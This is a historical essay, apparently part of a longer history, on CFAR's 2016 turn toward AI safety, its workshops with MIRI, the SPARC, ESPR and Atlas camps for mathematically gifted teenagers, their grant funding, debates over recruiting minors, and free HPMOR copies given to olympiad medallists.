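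By the end of 2016, CFAR had also run "CFAR for ML Researchers" and a "Workshop on AI Safety Strategy". A reader of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* (2016) asked about their results. The machine-learning workshop had about 23 participants and was partly about AI risk. CFAR ran it without MIRI, but one attendee later thought it was much like the joint workshops for computer scientists that followed in 2018.

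In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended a grant to CFAR of $1,035,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy said it was interested in the workshops mainly because they introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. It added that CFAR was "particularly interested in growing the talent pipeline" for work on AI risk. The grant helped pay for a European summer camp that year, so Open Philanthropy had decided to fund CFAR months before CFAR announced a change of mission.

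Only $120,000 of the money was for the camp, a pilot version of SPARC for about twenty students. Most of the rest, $720,000, was listed in the budget as organisational improvements, such as higher salaries, an executive assistant and outside accountants. CFAR also planned to spend $100,000 on workshop scholarships. It badly needed the money because its fundraiser the previous winter had left it with very small reserves. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR's management fell below the standard it normally expected and had improved little in two years.

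Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, because it believed that CFAR had already drawn some talented people into work on AI. Conversations with CFAR and comments by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led it to think that the workshops had played a significant part in the founding of the institute, a charity concerned with AI and other catastrophic risks. The 2015 summer fellows programme also appeared to have found researchers for MIRI. Open Philanthropy's third example, from outside AI, was the founder of Wave, a company that makes it cheaper to send money abroad, who credited CFAR with some of the company's success.

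These are reasonable grounds for a bet but weak measurements, because they rest largely on the word of people who liked the workshops. Between deciding on the grant and publishing its reasons, Open Philanthropy finished an evaluation of MIRI and substantially lowered its estimate of how much good a new MIRI researcher would do. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning, when the field needed more people who had one. It asked CFAR to publish how many alumni had significantly changed their plans, and it intended to find out how likely the scholarship holders would have been to come without the money.

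Open Philanthropy kept funding CFAR and had given it more than $3.5 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $1.6 million, and Effective Altruism Funds over $300,000.

### The change of mission

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) announced on 3 December that CFAR cared a lot about AI safety in particular and would work mainly with the small groups of people trying to reduce existential risk. She wanted CFAR to have a mission simple enough to organise its work around, like the one the Singularity Institute had acquired under Muehlhauser. She argued that AI safety was limited less by how many people endorsed it than by how well those people thought, both alone and together. She saw making AI safe as a research problem on which nobody yet held opinions that others could simply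 copy.

She said CFAR would concentrate on students, researchers and managers in AI who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" willing to work on how to think well about such a confusing subject. She defended the narrower audience by asking readers whether they would rather have poor rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker whose skills were poor.

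Salamon wanted CFAR to spread skill in reasoning, which she called "Brier boosting", rather than its own views on AI, which she called "signal boosting". The first term refers to the Brier score, which measures the error in forecasts. The commenter Jonah Sinick pointed out that a lower score is better, so boosting it would mean making worse forecasts.

His more substantial objection was that the score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance scores 0.25 and one who gave it 40% scores 0.36. A forecaster who gave it 1% scores about 0.98, and one who gave it one chance in a million scores almost exactly 1, despite thinking the event ten thousand times less likely. Sinick preferred a score based on the logarithm of the probability, which separates the last two forecasters widely. Many disagreements about AI risk are between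 people who think the chance of disaster is small and people who think it is negligible.

CFAR kept the ordinary workshops. Salamon expected to put about as much development time into them as before, though with less direct focus. She valued an independent community of people interested in rationality, and CFAR still needed the fees. CFAR gave up its official neutrality and no longer considered the general educated public its main audience.

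In *Further discussion*, published nine days later, she set out which benefits of neutrality CFAR would try to preserve. Staff would give students all the information the students would want, including information the staff thought likely to lead them to the wrong conclusion. They would introduce students to skilled thinkers of any persuasion and avoid any method that worked less well once people knew how it worked. That last rule is demanding for an organisation that recruits, and it is fair to apply it to the earlier period. Choosing participants with AI in mind, without always telling them so, would probably have broken it.

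Salamon found the new position hard to put into words. She added a note to her first post saying that CFAR would still develop rationality more broadly "even though our aim is explicitly AI Safety", then deleted the note after a reader told her that the framing mattered a great deal. She tried again on another discussion site, under Zolayvar's post *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016). There she proposed "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and admitted that she had not worked out how to say what she meant. Readers of the new mission statement on CFAR's website complained of jargon, and one noted that it used "existential risk" and "AI safety" without explaining them.

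### Objections from supporters

Some of the people who objected agreed with Salamon about AI. They told her that CFAR should stay neutral precisely because AI was so important, as a neutral CFAR could bring in people who would be wary of an open focus on AI. One such wary person commented on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. They had enjoyed a workshop that May and had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". They were very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI and did not want their friends to associate them with it. Another reader summed up CFAR's part in bringing people to the San Francisco area as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk), and asked whether this would now become harder. Someone replied that fewer people might come, but that those who did would be better suited to AI safety.

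The dispute was about the community-first strategy. The critics were defending Yudkowsky's 2009 view that a teacher should gather a wide range of people and accept losing most of them. Salamon had come to think that CFAR was too small to teach everyone, and that a few people already working on the problem would benefit more.

Others worried about trust. One asked whether AI had been "their endgame all along", now that CFAR had built a following. Salamon's account of her own motives partly supports this suspicion, but it is unfair to the staff as a whole, since Galef and Smith had joined for other reasons. One donor had given only modestly because he suspected CFAR of a bias towards certain causes, and now that CFAR had confirmed this, he would not give "even 1 cent". But another reader felt "a lot of relief" that CFAR was going to be transparent about its goals.

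The most detailed criticism came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first minicamps, in 2011. He expected the new mission to damage the teaching. If CFAR's staff believed that AI was the top priority and spent their working hours and evenings mostly with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and promote only ways of reasoning that led to that belief. They would also find it hard to notice that they were failing, because AI risk has no measure like the world's average temperature, which anyone can look up to see whether a campaign against global warming is succeeding. He also asked how many of the best experts would still be able to tell CFAR that it had failed if CFAR had trained them all.

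He was happy for half of CFAR's seminars to be about AI, but objected to making AI the purpose of the whole organisation. He was also disappointed by the results of five years of teaching. He had hoped for rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympians, but saw only a few fairly contented families, an annual party and one or two institutes doing research whose success nobody could check until it was too late.

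Another commenter replied that he had left out some of the community's achievements. The wider community had produced start-ups unrelated to AI, and volunteers inspired by CFAR had helped the Future of Life Institute hold the conference that led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million for AI safety. Another thought that people could plan together more easily if they all knew that everyone else was committed to AI safety. These replies show that the community was useful to the AI cause, but they do not address the lawyer's worry that students would learn only the reasoning that supported that cause. Salamon's promise to give students unwelcome information was a better answer, but it depended on the staff recognising such information.

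One reader suggested starting a new organisation for AI and letting CFAR keep its name and neutrality. Salamon doubted there was enough money or staff to run a good independent rationality organisation in CFAR's place. But she said Galef would start a small offshoot, Convergence, which would take no position on AI and would help effective altruists hold double-crux conversations with people in technology and universities.

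### AI Risk for Computer Scientists (2018–2020)

The new mission's main product was a series of workshops that CFAR ran with MIRI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists eight in 2018 and many more in 2019. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, each lasted four days and took place at the house in Bodega Bay, a former bed and breakfast. They were free, while the ordinary workshops cost up to several thousand dollars, and the organisers paid for travel from anywhere in the world. The organisers looked for participants largely in communities whose way of thinking seemed to suit the problem of AI risk, such as functional programmers, who build software out of functions in a style close to mathematics. Each group had 15 to 20 people, and the staff came mostly from MIRI and CFAR.

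Arthur, a French computer scientist, attended in 2019 and wrote a detailed account, *AIRCS Workshop*. He had reached MIRI by the route its founders hoped for, reading HPMOR and then the Sequences. He applied for a job after Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post in which Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's recruiter, urged effective altruists who were software engineers to apply. Arthur took an online quiz and had two hour-long calls with a researcher. MIRI then invited him to the workshop to meet him before deciding whether to take him as an intern. It also set him a two-day programming task and paid him well for it.

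Most sessions lasted 70 minutes, and the staff repeated them for small groups. Many were standard CFAR classes, including double crux, which participants practised on either AI or a personal problem. Participants also did three rounds of "circling", a group exercise in noticing and describing one's feelings. One participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI. In one session on AI, Salamon had people list reasons thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. They suggested that it might speed up the technology or leave some people too frightened to do anything.

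In a talk on when human-level AI might arrive, Shlegeris compared the activity of all the neurons in a brain with the capacity of computers. He concluded that today's supercomputers should be able to simulate a person, and that future ones should be able to simulate the whole of evolution. Then he asked the audience what was wrong with the argument. Arthur thought it ignored how hard it is to make any program work, let alone one of that size. Arthur gave a milder answer, partly because the full one was hard to convey and partly because he doubted it would help him get the job.

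Using a workshop as a job trial worked against CFAR's promise to let people follow the arguments wherever they led, because an applicant has a reason to keep his doubts to himself. It also made the personal exercises awkward. Arthur's most pressing problem was that he needed a salary, and the instructor helping him with it might have a say in whether he was hired.

Arthur told the staff that he would gladly see a hundred researchers spend their careers on AI risk if there were even a 2% chance of AI destroying all life within a century, and asked why they thought the chance was that high. One replied that human-level AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away. Double crux worked as CFAR intended. Soon after the class on it, Arthur found the point on which he and most of the staff differed, though he remained unconvinced. He was much more pessimistic than they were about the future of research,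 because he thought companies would not pay for decades of basic science and universities could not afford it.

MIRI turned Arthur down a few days after the workshop. Shlegeris explained in a comment that he had expected Arthur to know too little about AI safety to start at once, and that inviting him was a gamble, taken because he was a very good programmer. Salamon added that the workshops were only partly for MIRI's recruiting. Some participants went straight to MIRI, and some joined other organisations working on AI safety. Others found that the field did not suit them, which she also counted as a good result, and some came back several times over months or years. Edward Kmett, a well-known functional programmer who worked with MIRI, went to perhaps eight or ten workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with other programmers.

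By late 2019, about half of the time CFAR's staff spent at workshops went to programmes for possible alignment researchers. Over the previous two years, ordinary workshops, reunions and other alumni events had together taken about 30%. Effective altruists often asked Salamon why she ran these at all. She answered that CFAR was teaching unusual mental techniques, which was "a tricky and scary thing to do", and that it needed to try them on a variety of thoughtful people who would say when something was a terrible idea. If CFAR worked only with people worried about AI, the techniques might end up suiting only them. The lawyer had made much the same point three years earlier.

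MIRI and CFAR held their last joint workshop in early 2020, before the pandemic. CFAR then held no public workshops for about five years. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), its staff announced two pilot workshops of the ordinary kind and asked people to call the organization "A Center" for Applied Rationality, because they no longer wanted it to look like the only one. Its mission page now mentions AI once, between bioengineered weapons and climate change, and the sample schedule has no class on AI.

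## SPARC and the camps for gifted teenagers (2012–2026)

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) teaches skills like those in CFAR's workshops to high-school students who are very good at mathematics. It is free, lasts one to two weeks, and has run every summer since 2012. At first it had no classes on AI risk, but within three years its organisers were proposing some. Two larger ventures for teenagers followed, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) and the short-lived Atlas Fellowship.

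### A week in August 2012

Muehlhauser announced the camp in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, one of a series of posts on how donors could "purchase AI risk reduction". He put the cost at roughly $30,000. The camp would have no classes on existential risk, he wrote, but it would "attract young talent toward efficient altruism in general". (The name "effective altruism" was new, and people still varied it.)

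The first camp ran from 6 to 13 August. The organisers filled it by writing directly to students they wanted. A commenter pointed out that three of the seven best-known mathematics and science camps ran until 11 August, so SPARC was competing with them for the same teenagers. He or she suggested starting a week later in future years if possible.

Another commenter doubted that the world needed SPARC, because established camps such as Ross and PROMYS had experienced teachers and far more money. He suggested letting those camps teach the mathematics and approaching their students a few years later. Someone replied that those camps taught different material and "don't put these young students into contact with us", and asked how he would measure effectiveness. He wasn't sure, and nobody in the exchange proposed a measure.

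Commenters mostly attacked one of Muehlhauser's reasons for wanting young people, his belief that they are better at inventing mathematics. One asked whether the institute would turn away the mathematical physicist Edward Witten, then 60. The reply was that it would not, because aiming at the young did not mean refusing anyone older. Another cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, which found that mathematicians publish most in their late twenties or early thirties and later fall to less than a quarter of that rate, though the average quality of their work hardly changes with age. The same commenter then recalled once citing studies that found middle-aged scientists the most productive.

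Even if Simonton was right, a peak at about thirty is nearly as good a reason to recruit undergraduates as high-school students. The organisers hoped to run a camp for undergraduates too if they could find the money. His point that the young are less tied to a career is a better argument for recruiting in high schools, because a sixteen-year-old has not yet chosen a degree.

### Inside the camp

Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, and Steinhardt organised SPARC with CFAR. Both had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Steinhardt later told MIRI that mathematicians might not have the best skills for its work. Critch wrote in *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* that the organisers looked for students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions. Critch taught at the camp, and so did Yan Zhang, another olympiad contestant, who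 now directs it.

Critch expected the second camp to keep the three aims of the first. It would teach mathematical tools for thinking about very large decisions, such as those that depend on the risk of a public policy or the efficiency of a charity. It would train students to notice common biases, for instance in choosing a career. It would also give them practice in working habits and in talking to strangers, so that they could join teams "that will work on important problems". The only AI on this list was basic machine learning, one of the mathematical tools.

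Evan Chen attended in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counsellor in 2015. He wrote *Things SPARC* because he found it hard to explain what he had learned. *Things SPARC* describes classes on Bayes' theorem, posture and "aversion factoring" (working out why one avoids something, such as exercise, and fixing the cause), though on paper the camp looked like one for mathematics or computing. Chen learned to climb trees in a class on expanding one's comfort zone. He estimated that he learned about a quarter of his everyday life skills at SPARC, including how to tell whether he was 90% or only 70% confident of something. He thought people underrated the value of the other students, because it is hard to become reflective alone.

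Chen's long list of what he learned does not mention AI risk or effective altruism. But in March 2018 he added a warning that SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015 and that his own values had changed too. He did not explain the new direction.

By then the organisers had told at least one funder that AI safety would be part of the camp. In 2015 they applied to the Future of Life Institute, arguing that AI was more likely to turn out well if the next generation of AI researchers was thoughtful and cared about safety. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) quotes their proposal. They planned many classes on AI and related technical subjects, and two specifically on AI's effects on society. They would also help students choose careers that did a lot of good, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". The institute awarded a three-year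 grant, worth about $30,000 a year in 2016 and 2017.

The proposal may exaggerate how much of the camp was about AI, because applicants to a charity worried about AI have an incentive to emphasize it. Still, the proposal was a clear change from 2012, when Muehlhauser ruled out classes on existential risk.

The organisers kept in touch with former students and saw some of their later interests as a sign of success. In *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*, an appeal from about 2015, Critch wrote that mathematically talented young people often fail to apply their analytical skills to their own lives or to the world. He cited an open letter about safety from AI experts to illustrate the need for people who do. As evidence that "SPARC is actually working", he pointed to alumni who were forming and joining groups at Harvard and MIT concerned with effective altruism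 and the future of humanity. Some of them might have joined anyway, since both universities attract students of this kind.

### What applicants and donors read

On its website in 2024, SPARC invited talented high-school students to "develop quantitative skills and apply them to the world". SPARC's *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth* promised small classes on subjects from causal modelling to cognitive science, and speakers including academics, chief executives and philanthropists. It described alumni as world-class researchers and leaders of valuable companies, and did not mention AI risk or effective altruism.

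Open Philanthropy had been much more direct in May 2016, when it recommended its first grant, of $304,000 over two years. It was "especially interested" in the chance that the camp would make students more aware of effective altruism and the issues its followers cared about, including the risks from advanced AI. It expected that if some of the most mathematically talented young Americans took an interest in effective altruism, they would also take an interest in the causes Open Philanthropy was likely to fund.

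The camp had cost about $90,000 in 2015 and had no full-time staff. Only one of its five main organisers, Salamon, was paid, and her main job was at CFAR. The grant covered half the salary of a logistics manager, as well as travel and events for alumni, and let SPARC keep some money in reserve. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to free Christiano, Steinhardt and the others for work it considered important. It could not yet measure what the camp had achieved, because the students were so young, and it relied heavily on its good opinion of the instructors.

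In 2018 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant at $560,000 over two years. It repeated its hope about effective altruism but left out AI, though it referred readers to the 2016 page for its reasons, so the shorter wording may mean little. In August 2022 it granted another $700,000 over two years. By August 2024, when it gave a last $180,000, it described SPARC almost as SPARC described itself, as a summer programme in quantitative and applied reasoning. But Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) still placed the money under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", its programme for increasing the number of people who work on dangers such as AI and pandemics.

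It called that final payment an "exit grant" and gave no reason for leaving. The foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money was withdrawing from a few smaller areas around then. That could explain the decision, though the timing is the only evidence. The four grants totaled $1,744,000.

In *SPARC applications are now live*, a former student told LessWrong readers that people around CFAR had started the camp "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA" (effective altruism), and that its focus had since widened. The student had attended only the summer before, so this account of the founding was secondhand, but it fits Muehlhauser's decision to list the camp among ways to reduce AI risk.

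Muehlhauser and Critch published their reasons, and SPARC's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's 2016 page before it appeared, so none of this was secret. But a parent would have had to look for these sources. LessWrong readers already knew roughly what the people behind the camp cared about. A family that had seen only the 2024 website would have learned about causal modelling but not about those concerns.

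### ESPR and the Atlas Fellowship

ESPR began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, a pilot camp that CFAR ran with part of its first large grant. The organisers renamed it ESPR in 2017. That May, Open Philanthropy recommended $340,000 over two years for a two-week camp of about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19, which it expected to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact".

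In 2019 Jan Kulveit became director of ESPR, and the camp moved its operations to a new legal entity in Prague, according to PAIR's *FAQs*. Open Philanthropy gave the newly independent camp $510,000 over two years. It expected a later grant of $4,715,000 to pay for summer camps and an alumni residency in London.

Over the same period, the funder's stated purpose moved closer to AI. Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017) placed the first grant under "growing and empowering the effective altruism community". The two later grants were meant to grow the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks.

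From 2022 the organisers could afford several camps a year, and in 2023 they took the name FABRIC. That summer they tried out PAIR, the Program on AI and Reasoning, which teaches students how current AI systems work and introduces mathematical theories of the human mind. They invited applications in *ASPR & WARP* for a camp in Taiwan, their first in Asia, and for another, WARP, in Oxford. WARP is a joint venture with SPARC and alternates between Europe and the United States.

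The organisers of ESPR described their purpose more modestly than its funder did. In *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, they wrote that they wanted to run camps that they "would have enjoyed and benefited from as teenagers", and listed AI safety among the subjects, along with game theory, cryptography and styles of communication. The list in *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* is almost identical but has "AI" instead of "AI safety", which is too small a difference to show whether the classes changed.

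The Atlas Fellowship was a similar but far more expensive attempt. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder started it in 2022. Their announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19 a free summer programme and a $50,000 scholarship each, or about $5 million in scholarships. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund each provided $5 million, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

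Atlas ran five eleven-day programmes in 2022, for 111 fellows from 18 countries. It looked for test scores and competition medals as well as signs of curiosity and independence, and its application included questions such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy human food or human music. In its second year it cut the scholarship to $10,000. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* told applicants that the risk from artificial general intelligence was now an elective, alongside climate change, ending poverty and "fun math puzzles". On its website, Atlas also listed "risks from advanced AI" among the global challenges it considered important. Applicants could therefore see the connection with AI more easily than students who read SPARC's website the following year.

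Open Philanthropy added grants of $1.8 million and $2 million, bringing its total to $8.8 million, about five times what it gave SPARC over eight years. Atlas closed in November 2023. Vollmer gave three reasons in Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023). Funders were no longer likely to pay for the hundreds of students a year he had hoped to reach, and the programme had been less successful than he had hoped. He and other staff also thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

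### The camps in 2026

SPARC, ESPR and PAIR all announced sessions for the summer of 2026. SPARC's ran from 22 July to 1 August at California State University, East Bay, according to Borderless' *SPARC Summer Program*. ESPR's dates were 26 July to 5 August and PAIR's were 22 August to 1 September, both at a sixteenth-century country house in Somerset, England. Each camp is free and takes about 30 students.

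SPARC is now its own nonprofit and costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year to run. In *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, its organisers wrote that quantitative trading firms had given $120,000 and that they did not want to depend on these sponsors alone. The appeal also shows how much the programme has changed since 2012. Students can take AI safety classes from people who have worked at MATS, which trains researchers in the field, or at BlueDot, which runs courses on it. The AI company Anthropic, the trading firm Citadel and the payments company Stripe have sent guest speakers. The organisers listed "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" among the skills they emphasise, along with estimation and causal inference. They still teach topology, and students have built the world's largest origami dragon and a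 zip line that delivers food between two buildings.

According to its *FAQ*, ESPR is funded by the grant-maker Carina Initiatives and has almost 400 alumni. The great majority are still at university or younger, so most have not yet started their careers.

### The argument over recruiting minors

Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, argued for early contact in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020). He credited many of his points to Claire Zabel, who had investigated ESPR's 2019 grant for Open Philanthropy. Other effective altruists had become pessimistic because several school programmes had won over very few students. Shlegeris replied that those programmes had been short and had barely selected their audience. He added that a few hours of talks would not have won over many undergraduates either. SPARC and ESPR chose their students carefully and had time to get to know them.

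Shlegeris thought that people become harder to recruit with age, at least from their thirties, and that teenagers have more free time and fewer people competing for their attention. He also thought that those who learned to think better early would have longer to practise. The drawback is that they take longer to start doing useful work. If good done a year later is worth 10% less, a recruit who is four years younger is worth 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, as much. Recruiting high-school students would have to be roughly a third cheaper to make up for this. Shlegeris found a saving of 35% plausible but gave no figures to support it.

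His evidence that early contact works was mostly personal. At a workshop he ran for a small group of fairly new effective altruists concerned with the long-term future, about two thirds raised their hands when he asked who had heard of the movement before turning 18. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, replied that this group was unusual. In a 2019 survey, the most engaged effective altruists had first heard of the movement at a median age of 22. Engagement was highest among people who got involved at 20, and those who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23. The survey may overstate how engaged young starters become, because anyone who was keen at 16 and lost interest at university was unlikely to fill it in.

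Todd also thought there was less to tell a high-school student. The advice to choose a quantitative subject and a good university is already common, whereas someone deciding where to work or donate can learn things that few other people would tell them.

Shlegeris also listed as an advantage that teenagers might be easier to "convert", because they have "lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". Some readers saw this as a moral problem. Several commenters disliked the word "convert", and one thought it dangerous to use about high-school students when cults and near-cults had grown up close to the movement. Shlegeris replied that it was a standard marketing term, but students who are easily impressed are also easier to mislead, whatever word is used.

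One commenter who first attended ESPR at 17 called it an "incredibly positive experience" and expected to do more good in life because of it. The commenter was still uneasy about recruiting minors, who are easily influenced by adults they respect, and knew others who had bad experiences. Those had more to do with the rationality teaching than with effective altruism, which the camp had not stressed. Someone replied that teenagers will absorb values from somewhere, so effective altruists may as well offer theirs, carefully. The former student objected that effective altruism asks for more of a person's life than most of the alternatives and is harder to leave.

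Good students also tend to want adults to like them. Another commenter pointed out that these students might enthusiastically endorse views they did not hold, which would make a camp look more successful than it was.

Shlegeris said little about parents, and one reader thought this a serious gap. A teenager might give away pocket money or drop a planned career because of something learned from effective altruists, and parents could reasonably object in public. Shlegeris himself had seen people stop doing mathematics for fun because they felt they ought to be studying AI safety, and he feared that starting very young would make people worse thinkers. He was less hesitant about effective altruism than about the rationality community, which sometimes led people into what he called "weird rabbit holes".

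One commenter defended ESPR by writing that the camp had changed over the years and was not trying to maximise the number of students who became effective altruists. That may well have been true of the people teaching there, even though their funder was paying to enlarge the community of people working on catastrophic risks. Salamon had promised in 2016 that CFAR would avoid any method that worked less well once people understood it. By that standard, the camps should have told applicants and their parents about the funder's aims, whatever the teachers' own aims were. Doing so would probably have put off few applicants, since a free fortnight with other clever teenagers is attractive anyway.

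The most concrete objection concerned safety. In 2017 CFAR let a man help at ESPR even though many of its staff already found him manipulative at times. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, and persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in, but the student had already decided not to go. The following year, several people publicly accused the man of abusing his partners, and CFAR found the accusations credible. In its 2019 account of its mistakes, CFAR wrote that it had no evidence of harm to any student and that the student he invited did not feel harmed. But it called the invitation "a clear violation of common sense ethics" and admitted that it had spent little time vetting volunteers.

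CFAR, which had already stopped inviting the man to youth programmes, now made it easier for staff to veto anyone they were unsure about. It also told ESPR's students and their parents about the accusations. A reader of Shlegeris's essay thought this "a terrible track record" for one of only two camps Shlegeris had praised, and wanted strong assurance that the organisers had learned from it before anyone started more camps. FABRIC, which has run ESPR since the split from CFAR, now accepts nobody under 16, meets minors at the airport, and has staff trained in first aid and crisis intervention.

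## Free copies for olympiad winners (2019–2026)

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked his readers to help get printed copies of HPMOR to gifted students. Two Russian projects later did this on a larger scale. Their organisers worked separately, but people have confused them, perhaps because both are called Mikhail. Mikhail Yagudin, of the group EA Russia, arranged for the novel to be given as a prize at mathematics olympiads. Mikhail Samin printed a Russian translation and began mailing it to olympiad winners in December 2022.

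### The proposal to the Long-Term Future Fund

Early in 2019 Yagudin applied for $28,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists for work meant to improve the distant future. The organisers of the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had informally agreed to hand out the novel as a prize if he found a sponsor. EGMO was due in Kyiv that April, and the IMO in Saint Petersburg in 2020. He hoped to add a leaflet by CFAR on effective altruism and rationality. He wrote in his application that the books would let the two communities "establish initial contact with about 650 gifted students", about 200 at EGMO and 450 at the IMO.

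Oliver Habryka, a manager of the fund who had earlier coordinated the parties for the novel's last chapter, argued for the grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). His main reason was that he had observed a substantial number of the community's leading people who had joined through the novel or credited it with much of their approach to the long-term future. They included some of that round's grant recipients and some of the people awarding the grants. He also thought the story taught scientific thinking unusually well, as Yudkowsky had hoped it would.

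The first of these arguments is based only on the successes. Habryka estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had read the novel, but he did not say how many of them enjoyed it and did nothing further. Grant-makers who owe their careers to a book are also likely to overrate it.

Habryka believed that olympiads select strongly for intelligence and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. Like Muehlhauser in 2012, he valued the contestants' youth. When a reader asked why he preferred mathematicians to scientists or engineers, he said that mathematics seemed closer to the technical problems of AI alignment, and that SPARC and ESPR were available to anyone the book inspired. Another reader cited research by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, who found that IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with PhDs from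 the top ten American mathematics departments. This is good evidence that gold medallists make great mathematicians, but it does not resolve Steinhardt's doubt about recruiting them.

Habryka was least sure of the team. He did not know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him, which he called "the weakest link in the argument". He was reassured by Yagudin's cooperation with SPARC and with the people who had printed the novel in Russian. Samin, who led the Russian printing, later wrote that his team had not cooperated with Yagudin at all, and that he had been surprised to learn of the proposal.

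### The objection about evidence

One reader of the fund's announcement objected that there were cheaper ways to interest the winners in effective altruism, such as introductory books that cost much less than $43 or a free link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. They also argued that Yagudin had chosen the teenagers who least needed help with reasoning, if teaching that was the aim. The reader saw no evidence that the grant was among the best ways to spend $28,000 on the long-term future, and thought that a newcomer who came across it would be disenchanted with the whole movement.

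Habryka replied that he was not trying to recruit the winners into effective altruism, and he thought it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade high-school students to join. He cared much more about helping them think about the long-term future, teaching them some basic tools of thought and letting them meet people with similar interests. He had seen at SPARC that olympiad winners lacked the skills the novel teaches. As for evidence, he held that a funder should back whatever it believes will work best, even when its reasons are hard to convey to outsiders, and then explain them as well as it can.

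Yagudin had a more practical answer. The olympiad organisers he had contacted had read HPMOR, and he did not think they would have agreed to give out any of the other books. If he was right, the cheaper alternatives were not an option for these contests, though the money could still have been spent on something else.

Habryka's account of the aim doesn't fit well with Yagudin's application, in which he proposed a first contact between the students and two communities. Yagudin agreed with the critic that the novel might not contain enough effective altruism, and hoped that the leaflet and the summer camps would make up for it. He also said that he had not approached the olympiad organisers as an effective altruist, to avoid risking the movement's reputation. The organisers may therefore have seen him as a sponsor offering a book they liked, without knowing that he hoped to introduce their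 contestants to a movement.

Other readers worried about the size of the gift. Each set had four hardback volumes and about 2,000 pages, and one commenter put its weight at two kilograms. Several thought a booklet of the opening chapters would cost less and put fewer people off. Habryka expected a full set to feel like a real prize. He had lent his printed copy to at least five people, and perhaps one of them would have read the novel if he had sent a link instead. Giving some contestants the booklet and others the full set would have helped settle the question, but Yagudin had no time to arrange that before Kyiv.

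### What happened to the money and the books

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended a grant for the books, but the fund did not pay for them. Its first announcement included the grant in a total of $923,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve each payment, was still considering the grant when a private donor, whom the fund does not name, decided to pay instead. The final list totals $875,150 because it leaves out Yagudin's $28,000 and another recommendation, for $20,000, that the centre had not approved.

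The books did reach Kyiv. Myers (2019), an outsider who handled the contest's IT and travelled with the British team, described the closing party in *Observations on EGMO 2019*. The organisers had boxes of books and a list of countries, and gave each team's leader one set for every medallist. All four British contestants had won medals, so their deputy leader received sixteen hardbacks. Some medallists had little luggage allowance left for the books, because their suitcases had weighed 19.9 kg on the flight in and the limit was 20 kg.

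Myers wrote that a "mysterious entity" was using the gift to try to recruit medallists to its cause, and he called the novel the "foundational text" of its movement. He was at least partly joking, but this was the impression Habryka had wanted to avoid.

Habryka had written that all 650 contestants would receive books because all of them counted as medallists. That was wrong in Kyiv, where, according to EGMO, 112 of the 196 girls who took part won medals (19 gold, 37 silver and 56 bronze). At one set each, they would have received 112 sets, little more than half of the 200 or so in the application. Yagudin's last estimate of the printing cost was $34 to $40 a set, so those sets would have cost roughly $3,800 to $4,500.

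The IMO was to receive the larger share. The 2020 contest went ahead, with contestants sitting it in their own countries. Steinberg (2020), in *Three-time maths Olympian William Steinberg on the 2020 IMO*, wrote that it was the first held remotely. Samin later said, mistakenly, that it had been cancelled, and that Yagudin should have returned most of the money. There was no closing party where boxes could be handed out. It is unclear whether anyone posted the books or returned the money, and only the copies in Kyiv have a witness.

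### Samin's Russian edition

Samin's project was much bigger and took no money from effective altruist funders. He paid for it through what he describes as the most heavily funded crowdfunding campaign in Russian history, and printed 21,000 three-volume sets. About 11,000 sets went to backers. Copyright prevented him from selling the rest.

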